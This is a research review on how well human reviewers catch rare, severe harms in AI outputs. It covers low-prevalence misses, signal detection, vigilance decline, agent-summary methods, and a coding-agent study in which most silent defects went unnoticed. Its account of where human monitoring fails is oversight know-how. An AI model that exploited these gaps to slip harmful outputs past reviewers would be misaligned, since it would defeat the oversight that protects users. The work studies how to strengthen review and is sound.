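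*The Future of Decisions From Experience* (Olschewski, Luckman and colleagues, 2023) lists other ways in which real choices differ from the laboratory task. Real outcomes often aren't numbers, may appear long after the decision, and can affect other people. When outcomes provoke strong feelings, as harmful side effects of medicines do, people seem to pay less attention to probabilities and more to the worst outcome. A reviewer who reads a disturbing transcript might therefore give it far more weight than Mason's participants gave to a loss of 40 points. But the reviewer has to recognize the harm first, whereas Mason's participants saw every loss as a number on the screen and couldn't mistake it for a good outcome.

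## How often do reviewers miss a rare bad item that is in front of them?

When a harmful output appears in the sample, the reviewer still has to notice it. Most of the evidence on how often people overlook rare items comes from visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. People miss a larger share of targets when prevalence, the share of images that contain a target, is low. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

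Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed the effect in 2005 using displays that somewhat resembled X-rayed luggage. People missed about 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, researchers have since found the effect in searches for letters, road hazards, skin lesions and cancers in mammograms.

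### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer can miss a harmful output because it looks much like a harmless one, or because the reviewer wants more evidence before flagging anything. Signal detection theory separates these causes. It assumes that every item arouses some level of suspicion, higher on average for bad items than for good ones, and that the reviewer flags whatever exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average suspicion for bad items and for good ones, in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold. It is zero when the threshold lies halfway between the two averages, and positive when the reviewer is reluctant to flag. If H is the share of bad items that the reviewer flags and F is the share of good items flagged by mistake, then

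d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, had ten young adults look for a tool among toys, clothes, birds and fruit in 1,400 displays. The average error rates give these values:

| Displays with a tool | Misses | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
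|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

Misses tripled and false alarms fell by more than a factor of ten. People's sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell tools from other objects, stayed the same, but they wanted more evidence before reporting a tool.

This pattern is typical. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a very large shift in criterion at low prevalence (a standardized effect of 1.80). The effect on sensitivity was 0.13 and not statistically significant. The true shift in criterion may be somewhat smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

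Raising the criterion is sensible for someone who only wants to make as few errors as possible. When prevalence falls from 50% to 2%, the odds against a target rise from 1 to 49, and the best criterion rises by ln(49)/d′, or about 1.05. Fleck and Mitroff's participants raised theirs by about 0.8, so they went three quarters of the way. But someone who cares about the cost of errors should flag an item when the evidence for harm, expressed as a likelihood ratio, exceeds

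[(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss),

where p is the prevalence. Policy A does serious harm once in 1,000 outputs, so with equal costs the evidence would have to favor harm by 999 to 1. If a miss costs 10,000 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold falls to about 0.1, and the reviewer should flag even outputs that look somewhat more like harmless ones. A habit that keeps errors few is therefore badly suited to looking for disasters.

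### Stopping early and pressing the wrong key

People also search less thoroughly when they expect to find nothing. Eye-movement studies described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that people look at fewer of the objects in each image as targets become rarer, so they never look at some of the targets.

Haste alone doesn't explain the effect, though. Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010) quotes an experiment in which 98% of simulated bags contained a target. People made more false alarms, as expected if they had lowered their criterion for answering "present", but they didn't give these very frequent answers any faster. Fleck and Mitroff also mention an experiment in which miss rates stayed relatively high even though people were penalized for answering too quickly.

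Some misses happen because people press the wrong key. After hundreds of empty displays, they may press "absent" just as they notice the target. Fleck and Mitroff let another ten people press a key to reverse their previous answer. Their miss rates were 8%, 19% and 27% before corrections and 4%, 10% and 10% afterward, and 94% of the corrections fixed a miss. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence has no effect on errors when people can correct themselves. That conclusion is too strong, because the group was small and its miss rate still rose from 4% to 10% as targets became rarer, even if the rise was not statistically significant. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 that people often miss some types of rare target even when they can correct their answers.

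A reviewer who spends a minute on each output and can return to it should make few slips of this kind. The reviewer is more likely to want too much evidence before calling an output bad, or to stop looking too early.

### Does training help?

Radiologists who screen mammograms for breast cancer are experts at looking for a rare target. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, secretly added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. They spread these over nine months, so the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where the prevalence was 50%.

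The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers that they or their colleagues had missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible to an expert who expected to find some. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but this difference could be due to chance.

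The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers, which Evans and colleagues argue should have made them less careful. The error rates imply a sensitivity of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so the criterion may not account for the whole difference. But with so few cases, the gap in sensitivity could also be due to chance.

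Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a similar pattern in newly trained airport screeners, who searched five sets of images. Banned objects were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners detected them better in that set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth, where the objects were rare again. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how far the criterion shifts. Experience with AI transcripts may help reviewers recognize harm, but there is little reason to expect it to protect them from the effects of rarity.

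### Rarer than one in a hundred

Few experiments go below a prevalence of 1%, because each participant would have to search thousands of images to see a handful of targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) avoided this problem by using data from Airport Scanner, a phone game whose players look for banned items in simulated X-rays of luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the game supplied about 200 million trials. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 types of item that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Each tenfold drop in frequency reduced detection by roughly the same number of percentage points.

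Policy A's harm, at 0.1% of outputs, would count as ultra-rare by this standard. However, the players' bags often contained other banned items, so players often had something to report even though each ultra-rare item seldom appeared. The players were also amateurs on their phones, and the game's designers chose which items would be rare. A miss rate of 73% is therefore a pessimistic guess for a careful reviewer. But the result also suggests that reviewers could miss more if A's harm takes several forms. If it takes ten, each occurs on average only once in 10,000 outputs, and a reviewer who is alert to one form may not be looking for the others.

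### Watching for hours

People who watch a continuous stream also miss rare targets. The work of wartime radar operators prompted the classic experiment, which Norman Mackworth published in 1948. For two hours, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and tried to report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

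More recent experiments simulated surveillance with several cameras. Participants failed to detect threats correctly about 45% of the time when only two occurred in two hours, according to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013).

In vigilance experiments the signal soon disappears, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays visible until the expert moves on. Someone watching an AI agent act in real time is like Mackworth's participants, and can miss a harmful command if distracted for a few seconds. A distracted reviewer can reread a saved transcript. But reading 3,000 outputs takes about 50 hours, and a tired reviewer may skim without realizing that anything needs a second look.

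### When rarity makes people flag more

In some experiments, people instead broadened what they counted as a target when targets became rare. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), people judged whether dots ranging from purple to blue were blue. As blue dots became rarer, they began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, people saw neutral faces as threatening. This happened even when the researchers warned people about the change and paid them to resist it.

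In one of these experiments, according to Scientific American, the researchers prepared hundreds of mock research proposals that ranged from ethical to unethical and had independent raters check them. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected innocuous ones. Judging written proposals is much closer to judging AI outputs than searching for tools is.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that when an item becomes rare, people can report it less or more often, depending on whether they learn if each answer was right. They analyzed 51 people who judged whether dots were blue or purple, with the share of blue dots dropping from 50% to 10% partway through. With feedback after every answer, people called fewer dots blue once blue was rare, and missed some that were clearly blue. Without feedback,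 they called more dots blue. Their ability to tell the colors apart was largely unchanged in both cases.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how often they answer "no," suspect they have become too strict and start to accept doubtful cases. People with feedback notice that most of their errors are now false alarms, because there are many more chances to make one, and become stricter. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had first worked with feedback did not widen the category afterwards. They seem to have kept the strict standard they had learned.

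In later studies, feedback still matters, but the reversal is less consistent. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, had 803 people judge whether skin lesions were cancerous. With feedback, people missed more cancers at 20% prevalence than at 50%. Without it, their criterion didn't change significantly. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people search for a letter T among Ls at 80% and 20% prevalence. With feedback, 106 people missed more targets at the lower prevalence. Without it, 98 others showed no reliable change in misses but made more false alarms. In a study that Lyu and colleagues cite, fingerprint examiners missed more rare targets with feedback, and their criterion didn't shift without it.

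Despite these results, rarity may still cause misses among reviewers of AI outputs, who seldom learn what they missed. Fleck and Mitroff's participants got no feedback, and their misses still tripled. They had been warned that targets would usually be rare, and were told before each set of displays how common targets would be. People may become strict because they know that targets are rare, whether they learn it from feedback or from instructions. Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021), in *Great expectations*, add that without feedback, people who assume that hard-to-spot targets are rare can stop looking before they find any, then take finding none as proof that they were right.

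Most people who review AI systems for safety know that serious harm is rare. The feedback they get is also likely to be one-sided. Wolfe notes that airport screeners learn whether a suspect bag held a threat because someone opens it, while a threat that gets through probably produces no feedback. If colleagues check only what a reviewer flags, the only mistakes the reviewer learns about are false alarms, which should make the reviewer more reluctant to flag items. Rarity therefore seems likely to increase misses, though perhaps by less than in experiments with full feedback, which Caruso and colleagues found to enlarge the shift toward reluctance.

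A reviewer could also make both errors in the same batch, since widening a concept affects how they judge borderline cases they are already looking at, while quitting early makes them miss targets they never examine. They might start marking slightly curt answers as harmful while overlooking a dangerous command in the middle of a long log.

False alarms make policies harder to compare. Suppose a reviewer misses 30% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The reviewer will flag about 1.07% of policy A's outputs and 1.00% of policy B's, although A does harm a hundred times as often. By the formula for comparing two rates, telling these rates apart would take about 345,000 outputs per policy, compared with about 8,100 if the reviewer made no errors. The counts are of little use until someone checks the flagged outputs again.

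A shifting standard could be a bigger problem. If B produces fewer clearly bad answers than A, a reviewer who reads the policies in separate batches may judge B by a wider definition of harm and report similar numbers of harmful answers for both. No experiment has tested this with AI policies, but it follows from what Levari and colleagues found.

### From appearance to verdict

For a harmful output to change the reviewer's choice, it has to appear in the sample, the reviewer has to notice it, and the reviewer has to give it enough weight. The chance that all of this happens is

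P(appears) × P(noticed, if it appears) × P(weighed, if noticed).

With 50 outputs from policy A, the chance that at least one is harmful is 4.9%. If the reviewer misses 30% of harmful outputs, the chance of noticing one falls to 3.4%. If 90% of the reviewers who notice one reject A because of it, about 3.1% of all reviewers will reject A for the right reason. The 90% is only an illustration, but even at 100% the result would be 3.4%.

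If a policy's outputs are harmful with probability p, a reviewer who reads n of them and misses each harmful one with probability m has a 1 − [1 − p(1 − m)]ⁿ chance of noticing at least one. Policy A does harm once in 1,000 outputs, so a reviewer who misses 30% of its harmful outputs has the same chance of noticing one as a reviewer who misses none would have if A did harm 0.7 times in 1,000.

| Share of harmful outputs missed | Chance of noticing one in 50 outputs | Outputs needed for a 95% chance |
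|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3,000 |
| 10% | 4.4% | 3,300 |
| 30% | 3.4% | 4,300 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 6,000 |
| 73% | 1.3% | 11,100 |

The 10% row matches Fleck and Mitroff's participants who could correct their answers, the 30% row matches the radiologists in the clinic, and the 73% row matches the game players. With only 50 outputs, sample size limits the reviewer far more than attention does. For a reviewer with a 30% miss rate, perfect attention would raise the chance of catching a bad output from 3.4% to 4.9%, while reading 100 outputs at the same miss rate would raise it to 6.8%.

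Misses also make a clean review less reassuring. A reviewer who finds no harm in 3,000 outputs can rule out harm rates above about 1 in 1,000 if they never miss a harmful output, but only rates above about 1 in 700 if they miss 30% of them. They also need to know their miss rate to calculate the second limit.

These figures assume that each harmful output has the same chance of being overlooked. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people searched the same displays twice. Where a display held two kinds of target, people missed the same kind both times in 12.8% of displays, compared with the 6.8% that independent errors would produce. Some targets are harder to find than others. If a 30% miss rate means that a reviewer always overlooks three kinds of harm in ten, reading more outputs will never reveal those three, and a policy with only those kinds of harm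 would look harmless however many outputs the reviewer read.

### When the target is a paragraph or a command

None of these miss rates comes from people reading AI transcripts, for which the rates could be higher or lower. Reviewers have the advantage of working more slowly, at about a minute per output. Fleck and Mitroff's participants answered in under three seconds on average, and airport screeners take three to five seconds per bag. Radiologists are closer to the reviewer's pace, spending 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Fleck and Mitroff expected that the effect would not occur in this slower work, and cited a laboratory study of radiologists that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. The later result from the mammography clinic suggests that working slowly is not enough to prevent the effect.

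People can recognize a tool among toys by its shape, but a reviewer has to understand a paragraph to recognize harm in it, and one who doesn't know the subject may miss it. These misses come from low sensitivity, meaning that the reviewer can't reliably tell harmful text from harmless text, so lowering the criterion for flagging would mostly produce false alarms. Visual targets can be this hard to detect too. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, 141 people missed 42% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 60% when a tenth did.

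People in laboratory search experiments usually know what they are looking for. A reviewer may have a list of forbidden actions, but serious harm can take a form that nobody thought to list.

The harmful part of an output is even rarer when outputs are long. Suppose all of A's outputs are agent logs of 200 commands, and a single command does the damage in each harmful log. Then one command in 200,000 is harmful. A reviewer can stop reading before reaching it, just as people searching an image leave some of the objects unexamined. The command may also look harmful only in combination with an earlier one, so a reviewer who reads every line can still miss it. Studies of people who review AI agents' work provide more direct estimates of how often this happens.

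## What do people infer about an AI policy from a set of examples?

In a few experiments, people judged an AI system after watching it act or reading its answers. This is much closer to a reviewer's task than searching luggage scans. But most of the systems people watched played simple games or controlled simulated robots, and the better system was the one with the higher score, not the one that did less harm.

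### Comparing groups of clips

In RLHF for robots, people usually compare short clips of behavior in pairs, often judging hundreds of pairs. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for comparing groups of clips instead.

Each clip shows one second of a simulated robot's movement. The software clusters similar clips and displays the clusters as branches on a circular chart. Clicking on a branch selects all its clips. The user picks two groups of clips, watches them side by side and decides which is closer to the desired behavior. The software converts this choice into preferences between single clips. For two groups of eight, it forms eight pairs and records the clip from the preferred group as the better one in each pair.

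Across six simulated tasks, policies trained this way reached an average reward 69% higher than policies trained on ordinary pairwise comparisons. Three of the tasks were to make a robot hop or run, and the others were to touch a target with a robot arm, drive a car to a finish line and cross a grid.

Simulated judges, not people, gave the feedback behind the 69% figure. They preferred whichever group had the higher average reward, with some random error. The simulation therefore assumes that reviewers can average a group of behaviors, which is one of the things a study of human reviewers would need to test. The simulated judges also used the true rewards to choose which groups to compare. When the software chose the groups, the gain was 41% and not statistically significant.

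Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning also used the tool to teach a robot to hop to the right, spending 21 minutes with each method. Comparing groups produced an average of 381 preferences per person, versus 204 from comparing pairs, and a slightly smaller share were wrong (10.8% versus 12.8%). The resulting policies earned 61% more reward, but ten people are too few to rule out chance.

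These results provide little evidence about rare harm. Kompatscher and colleagues measured reward, and all the clips in a comparison came from one agent in training, so nobody compared two policies. Rare harm could even go unnoticed, because the tool lets users remove outliers from a group before judging it. If a harmful clip stays in a group the user prefers, the software records that clip as better than the one it is paired with.

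### Showing the moments that matter

Other researchers have tried to help people judge an agent by choosing which moments to show them. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select the situations in which the agent's choice of action matters most. Many game-playing agents learn a value Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. The importance of a situation is the gap between its best and worst actions:

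I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a).

The algorithm runs the agent through 50 simulated games and keeps the five most important situations, with a short clip around each. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new situation with the most similar one already chosen to avoid near-identical scenes in the summary.

Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three agents that had learned to play a version of Pac-Man for 200, 400 or 2,000 games. Their average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time, without seeing the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents whenever they picked the better agent. Some summaries came from HIGHLIGHTS, some contained five random clips and some contained the first five clips of play.

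The odds of choosing correctly were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. If 60% of people chose correctly after random clips, 78% would do so after HIGHLIGHTS. Compared with the first five clips, the odds were 12 times as high. Those clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best one took more risks early in the game. In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

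In the second experiment, people chose better after seeing HIGHLIGHTS summaries than after seeing random clips, but they were about equally confident in both cases. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see only a short summary may not realize how much it leaves out.

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) used a similar idea to compare two policies that drove a simulated car on a highway. One had trained for longer and crashed once every 700 timesteps, and the other crashed once every 640. Many crashes were unavoidable because the car could only steer. An observer who only counted crashes would need about 1.3 million timesteps from each policy to tell them apart, by the formula for comparing two rates. But the less-trained policy also failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other handled.

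Sixty people each learned about both policies from ten critical states, ten random situations, or a minute of continuous driving. Critical states are situations where the best action is much better than the average one. People who saw random situations rated the two policies about equally. Those who saw critical states tended to rate the better policy higher, although the difference was not statistically significant. They were also significantly more willing to take control from the worse policy than from the better one, which was not true of either other group.

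Seeing critical states helped people tell the two policies apart, but it also increased their trust in both. They were less willing to take control from either policy, including the worse one.

In a separate study using the video game Pong, Huang and colleagues gave 72 people either a policy's win rate or a set of states that the policy supposedly treated as critical. Each set had at most one flaw. A wrong action in one of these states sharply reduced trust. Leaving out an important situation, which suggested that the policy didn't recognize its importance, had no clear effect on trust. People who review AI outputs could similarly react strongly to one bad medical answer but not notice that their sample contains no medical questions.

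Summaries like these could make rare harm much easier to find. Suppose one in 100 of policy A's decisions could cause serious harm and A gets a tenth of those decisions wrong, which gives its overall rate of 1 in 1,000. Five clips of these high-stakes decisions would include at least one failure about 41% of the time, compared with 0.5% for five random clips. But a reviewer who saw one failure in five clips might conclude that A fails 20% of the time. Amir and Amir warn that people may give specific events too much or too little weight, and recommend telling them how often each situation occurs.

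A summary can also leave out the worst failures, because its measure of importance comes from the agent's own estimates. An agent that deletes a company's only backup without recognizing the danger would rate that decision as routine. Developers of language models also don't usually have such estimates for every possible reply. *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes a newer method that summarizes policies in text and compares it with HIGHLIGHTS in a user study.

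### Showing where two agents disagree

Separate summaries are a poor way to compare two good agents, because both may face similar important situations and handle them equally well. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, instead show people where the agents would act differently. Their algorithm runs one agent and checks at every step what the other would do. When the two disagree, it follows both for a few more steps and measures the disagreement's importance by the difference in value between the situations they reach, using both agents' combined estimates. It then repeats this with the roles reversed, and people see the most important disagreements from each run.

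Seventy-four people used either these summaries or HIGHLIGHTS to choose between pairs of agents that played Frogger, a game about getting a frog across a road and a river. The best of the three agents averaged about 110,000 points, and the other two averaged about 55,000 and 50,000. In all three pairings, people who saw disagreements chose the better agent significantly more often than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS.

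With HIGHLIGHTS, many people chose the wrong agent even when the best one scored twice as high as its rival. Several said the best agent seemed indecisive, which Amitai and Amir trace to a single clip of the frog jumping back and forth between logs. People in the Pac-Man study also relied on single events, such as a ghost catching the weakest agent, but there the event pointed to the right answer. In both studies, a striking moment seems to have affected people's judgment of the whole agent, as research on memory for extremes would predict.

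A second study, in which 45 people judged the driving styles of simulated cars, had less clear results. Disagreement summaries did significantly better in one comparison, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. Neither study found a significant difference in confidence between the two methods.

The choice of formula could matter a great deal for spotting rare harm. Suppose an agent can take three actions, worth 10, 9 and −100 points. The importance of this situation is 110 by Amir and Amir's original formula and 37 by Huang and colleagues' formula, which subtracts the average value from the best. For the Frogger study, Amitai and Amir used a version of HIGHLIGHTS that subtracts the second-best value from the best, which gives an importance of 1. That version would tend to skip situations where disaster is possible but the agent has two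 good options, even though a safety reviewer would want to see them.

Disagreement summaries would also need changes before people could use them to compare language models. Two models almost always word their answers differently, so nearly every prompt would count as a disagreement. A single run on each prompt could also easily miss rare harm, because a language model's answers to the same prompt vary, whereas the game agents always took the action they valued most.

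### From seen answers to unseen tasks

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people guess a model's abilities from an answer they have seen. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them its answer to another, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

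For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues trained a model to predict people's reactions, and it predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Single failures therefore seem to influence beliefs more than single successes.

The guesses people make from examples can make a more capable model less useful. Suppose two models can do all arithmetic, and the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all of mathematics, and get more wrong answers than they would from the first.

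To measure this problem, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's beliefs matched each model's performance. If b is the believed chance of a correct answer, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score before normalization is

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b).

A larger α puts more weight on wrong answers and represents a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). GPT-4 had the best score of eight models at a threshold of 50% but the worst at 99%, where it scored 0.379 and the best model, the much smaller Alpaca, scored 0.392. That gap is small and comes from only 500 sampled question pairs, so the order of the models is uncertain.

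A more striking result is that all eight models scored below 0.4 at the strictest threshold. There the score is almost entirely the average doubt about questions the model gets wrong. People would therefore have given these wrong answers roughly a 60% chance of being right. (The beliefs in this calculation are also predictions from the trained model, not direct survey answers.)

Such errors may arise partly because people expect AI to find the same things hard as they do. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person, and did no better on problems that people found easy than on ones they found hard. Yet the 911 participants expected it to do worse on problems that were harder for people. They also lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy problem than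 when it failed a hard one.

More experience didn't fully correct this. In another experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI, and saw the result each time. The AI solved 66% of both easy and hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best plan was to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI had a name and a humanlike style, 55% of participants found this plan and 34% gave the AI every problem. When it appeared as a neutral "black box," 73% found the best plan and 15% gave it every problem.

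Dreyfuss and Raux also tested reactions to strange mistakes, using a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. About 900 current or expecting parents saw answers that other parents had rated as equally useless, but some of the mistakes were more understandable than others. For example, if someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is no help, but it's a more humanlike mistake than advice on baby food. Trust fell by 75% more after the stranger mistakes than after the more understandable ones, and 39% of people asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49%. This is direct evidence that how odd a mistake looks can affect people's judgment of an AI system, even when the answers are equally useless.

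A newer experiment only partly supports this. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. People then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment was designed to detect differences of about 5 cents, so it could have missed a smaller effect. People may also find a failure on a simple diagram less strange than an answer about baby food to a question about car seats.

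More failures lowered the bids only modestly. People bid 27 cents on average after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Some caution was reasonable, because ten attempts are limited evidence and participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves. But Anthis and colleagues had shown them a summary of the results, and bids still fell by less than a quarter when the failure rate rose fivefold.

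People also carry impressions from one kind of task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people whose opinion of the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an opinion 3 to 4 points higher, even when the tasks were unrelated. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI agent's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. A reviewer who reads 50 good answers about travel and cooking may therefore expect good answers about medication too.

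These experiments mostly concern whether an answer is correct, but *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) examines the choices an AI system makes on behalf of a user. People's predictions of GPT-4o's choices were closer to what people chose on average than to what GPT-4o chose. If reviewers fill the gaps in a sample this way, they may assume that a policy would avoid a harmful action because a sensible person would.

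### The missing experiment

None of these studies had people compare two sets of language-model outputs that differed only in a rare, severe failure. The driving study came closest, because its two policies crashed about equally often, but they differed in several other ways.

To run the missing experiment, researchers could collect real answers from one model and have independent raters score them. They would divide the answers into two sets with the same average rating, spread of ratings and typical length, and present the sets as the work of two assistants. In one set, they would replace an ordinary answer with a harmful one. Participants would read both sets and say which assistant they would release. Some participants should get two sets without the harmful answer, to show how often people prefer one set by chance.

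Set size should vary, for example 10, 50 and 200 answers. Comparing one failure in 50 with one in 200 (same count, lower rate) and four in 200 (same rate, higher count) would show whether people respond to the rate, the count or merely the presence of a failure. The answers would have to be short, because even at 15 seconds each, two sets of 200 take 100 minutes to read.

The planted failure should also vary independently in severity and salience. If people reject an assistant more often for answering a tax question with a soup recipe than for giving a wrong dose in a well-written medical answer, they are responding more to salience than to severity.

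After choosing an assistant, participants should estimate how often each one fails, list any bad answers they remember and then judge the planted answer on its own. Someone who calls it harmful but didn't list it probably overlooked or forgot it. Someone who listed it and still chose that assistant gave it too little weight. Someone who thinks it is a good answer lacks the knowledge to recognize the harm. The researchers shouldn't ask participants to flag bad answers while reading, except in a separate group, because flagging could change how they read.

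Results for different set sizes could also help distinguish averaging from memory for extremes. On a scale from 1 to 10, replacing an answer rated 8 with one rated 1 lowers the average by 0.7 points in a set of 10, but only by 0.035 in a set of 200. People who average should therefore find the choice much harder with large sets. People who judge by the worst answer they remember should reject the assistant at any set size if they noticed the failure.

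Another version could measure how much weight people give to the failure. The researchers would raise the quality of the other answers in the harmful set until participants chose the two assistants equally often. If that happened when those answers averaged 0.5 points better than the other assistant's, in a set of 50, people would be treating the harmful answer as about 25 points worse than an ordinary one. That would be far too little weight for policies A and B, where a harmful answer loses 10,000 points.

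Each participant should make only one or two choices, because anyone who has found one planted failure will start looking for more. Detecting that 60% of people choose the safer assistant, rather than the 50% expected by chance, takes about 194 people per condition. Distinguishing 60% in one condition from 70% in another takes about 356 people in each. An experiment with three set sizes and three levels of severity has nine conditions, so it would need about 3,200 people, which is large but still affordable.

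An experiment that plants a failure in every harmful set doesn't measure sampling error, so another group could read random samples from two policies with known failure rates. The researchers could also replace the short answers with records of an AI agent's work.

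## Do people who review the work of AI agents catch rare failures?

Most of the direct evidence on how people review AI agents' work is about code. In the main experiment, people accepted more than half of the faulty work that looked fine on the surface. Faults were common in that experiment, and people tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, so reviewers may do worse on a rare harm like policy A's.

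### Code that passes its tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six short Python programming tasks with the help of a coding agent. The researchers controlled the agent's code, which was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it had an obvious defect, such as returning an empty result, which made the automatic checks fail and triggered a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke a written requirement but passed the checks. For example, one function had to subtract refunds from a member's charges, but the agent's version ignored the refunds.

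Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

People readily noticed the visible failures, but they handed over faulty code in 43 (61%) of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.12 when the defect remained and 4.30 when they had fixed it, so reviewers' stated confidence would reveal little about whether they had missed a defect.

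The researchers traced what people did in each of the 71 tasks.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in general ways | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem other than the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants failed to notice the defect in 39 tasks, or 55%. They made some effort in most of these tasks, but the most common mistake was to rerun the supplied example or ask the agent to check its own work, neither of which was likely to expose the problem. A reviewer who missed 55% of policy A's harmful outputs would need to read about 6,700 outputs for a 95% chance of noticing a harmful one, compared with 3,000 for a reviewer who missed none.

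The miss rate depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed a scheduling function that merged back-to-back classes. The fix rate for silent defects also rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on the others, but some of the extra time may have gone into making the repair.

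Four of every six tasks contained some kind of defect. After participants learned their results on the first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. One participant said that failing a task made him suspect "a trap in the questions." Someone who reads outputs from policy A would rarely get such a warning.

People may be less likely to catch a silent defect when they haven't just seen a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, and only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If a single success can remove most of a person's alertness, very little should remain after hundreds of good outputs in a row. But those 11 tasks came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

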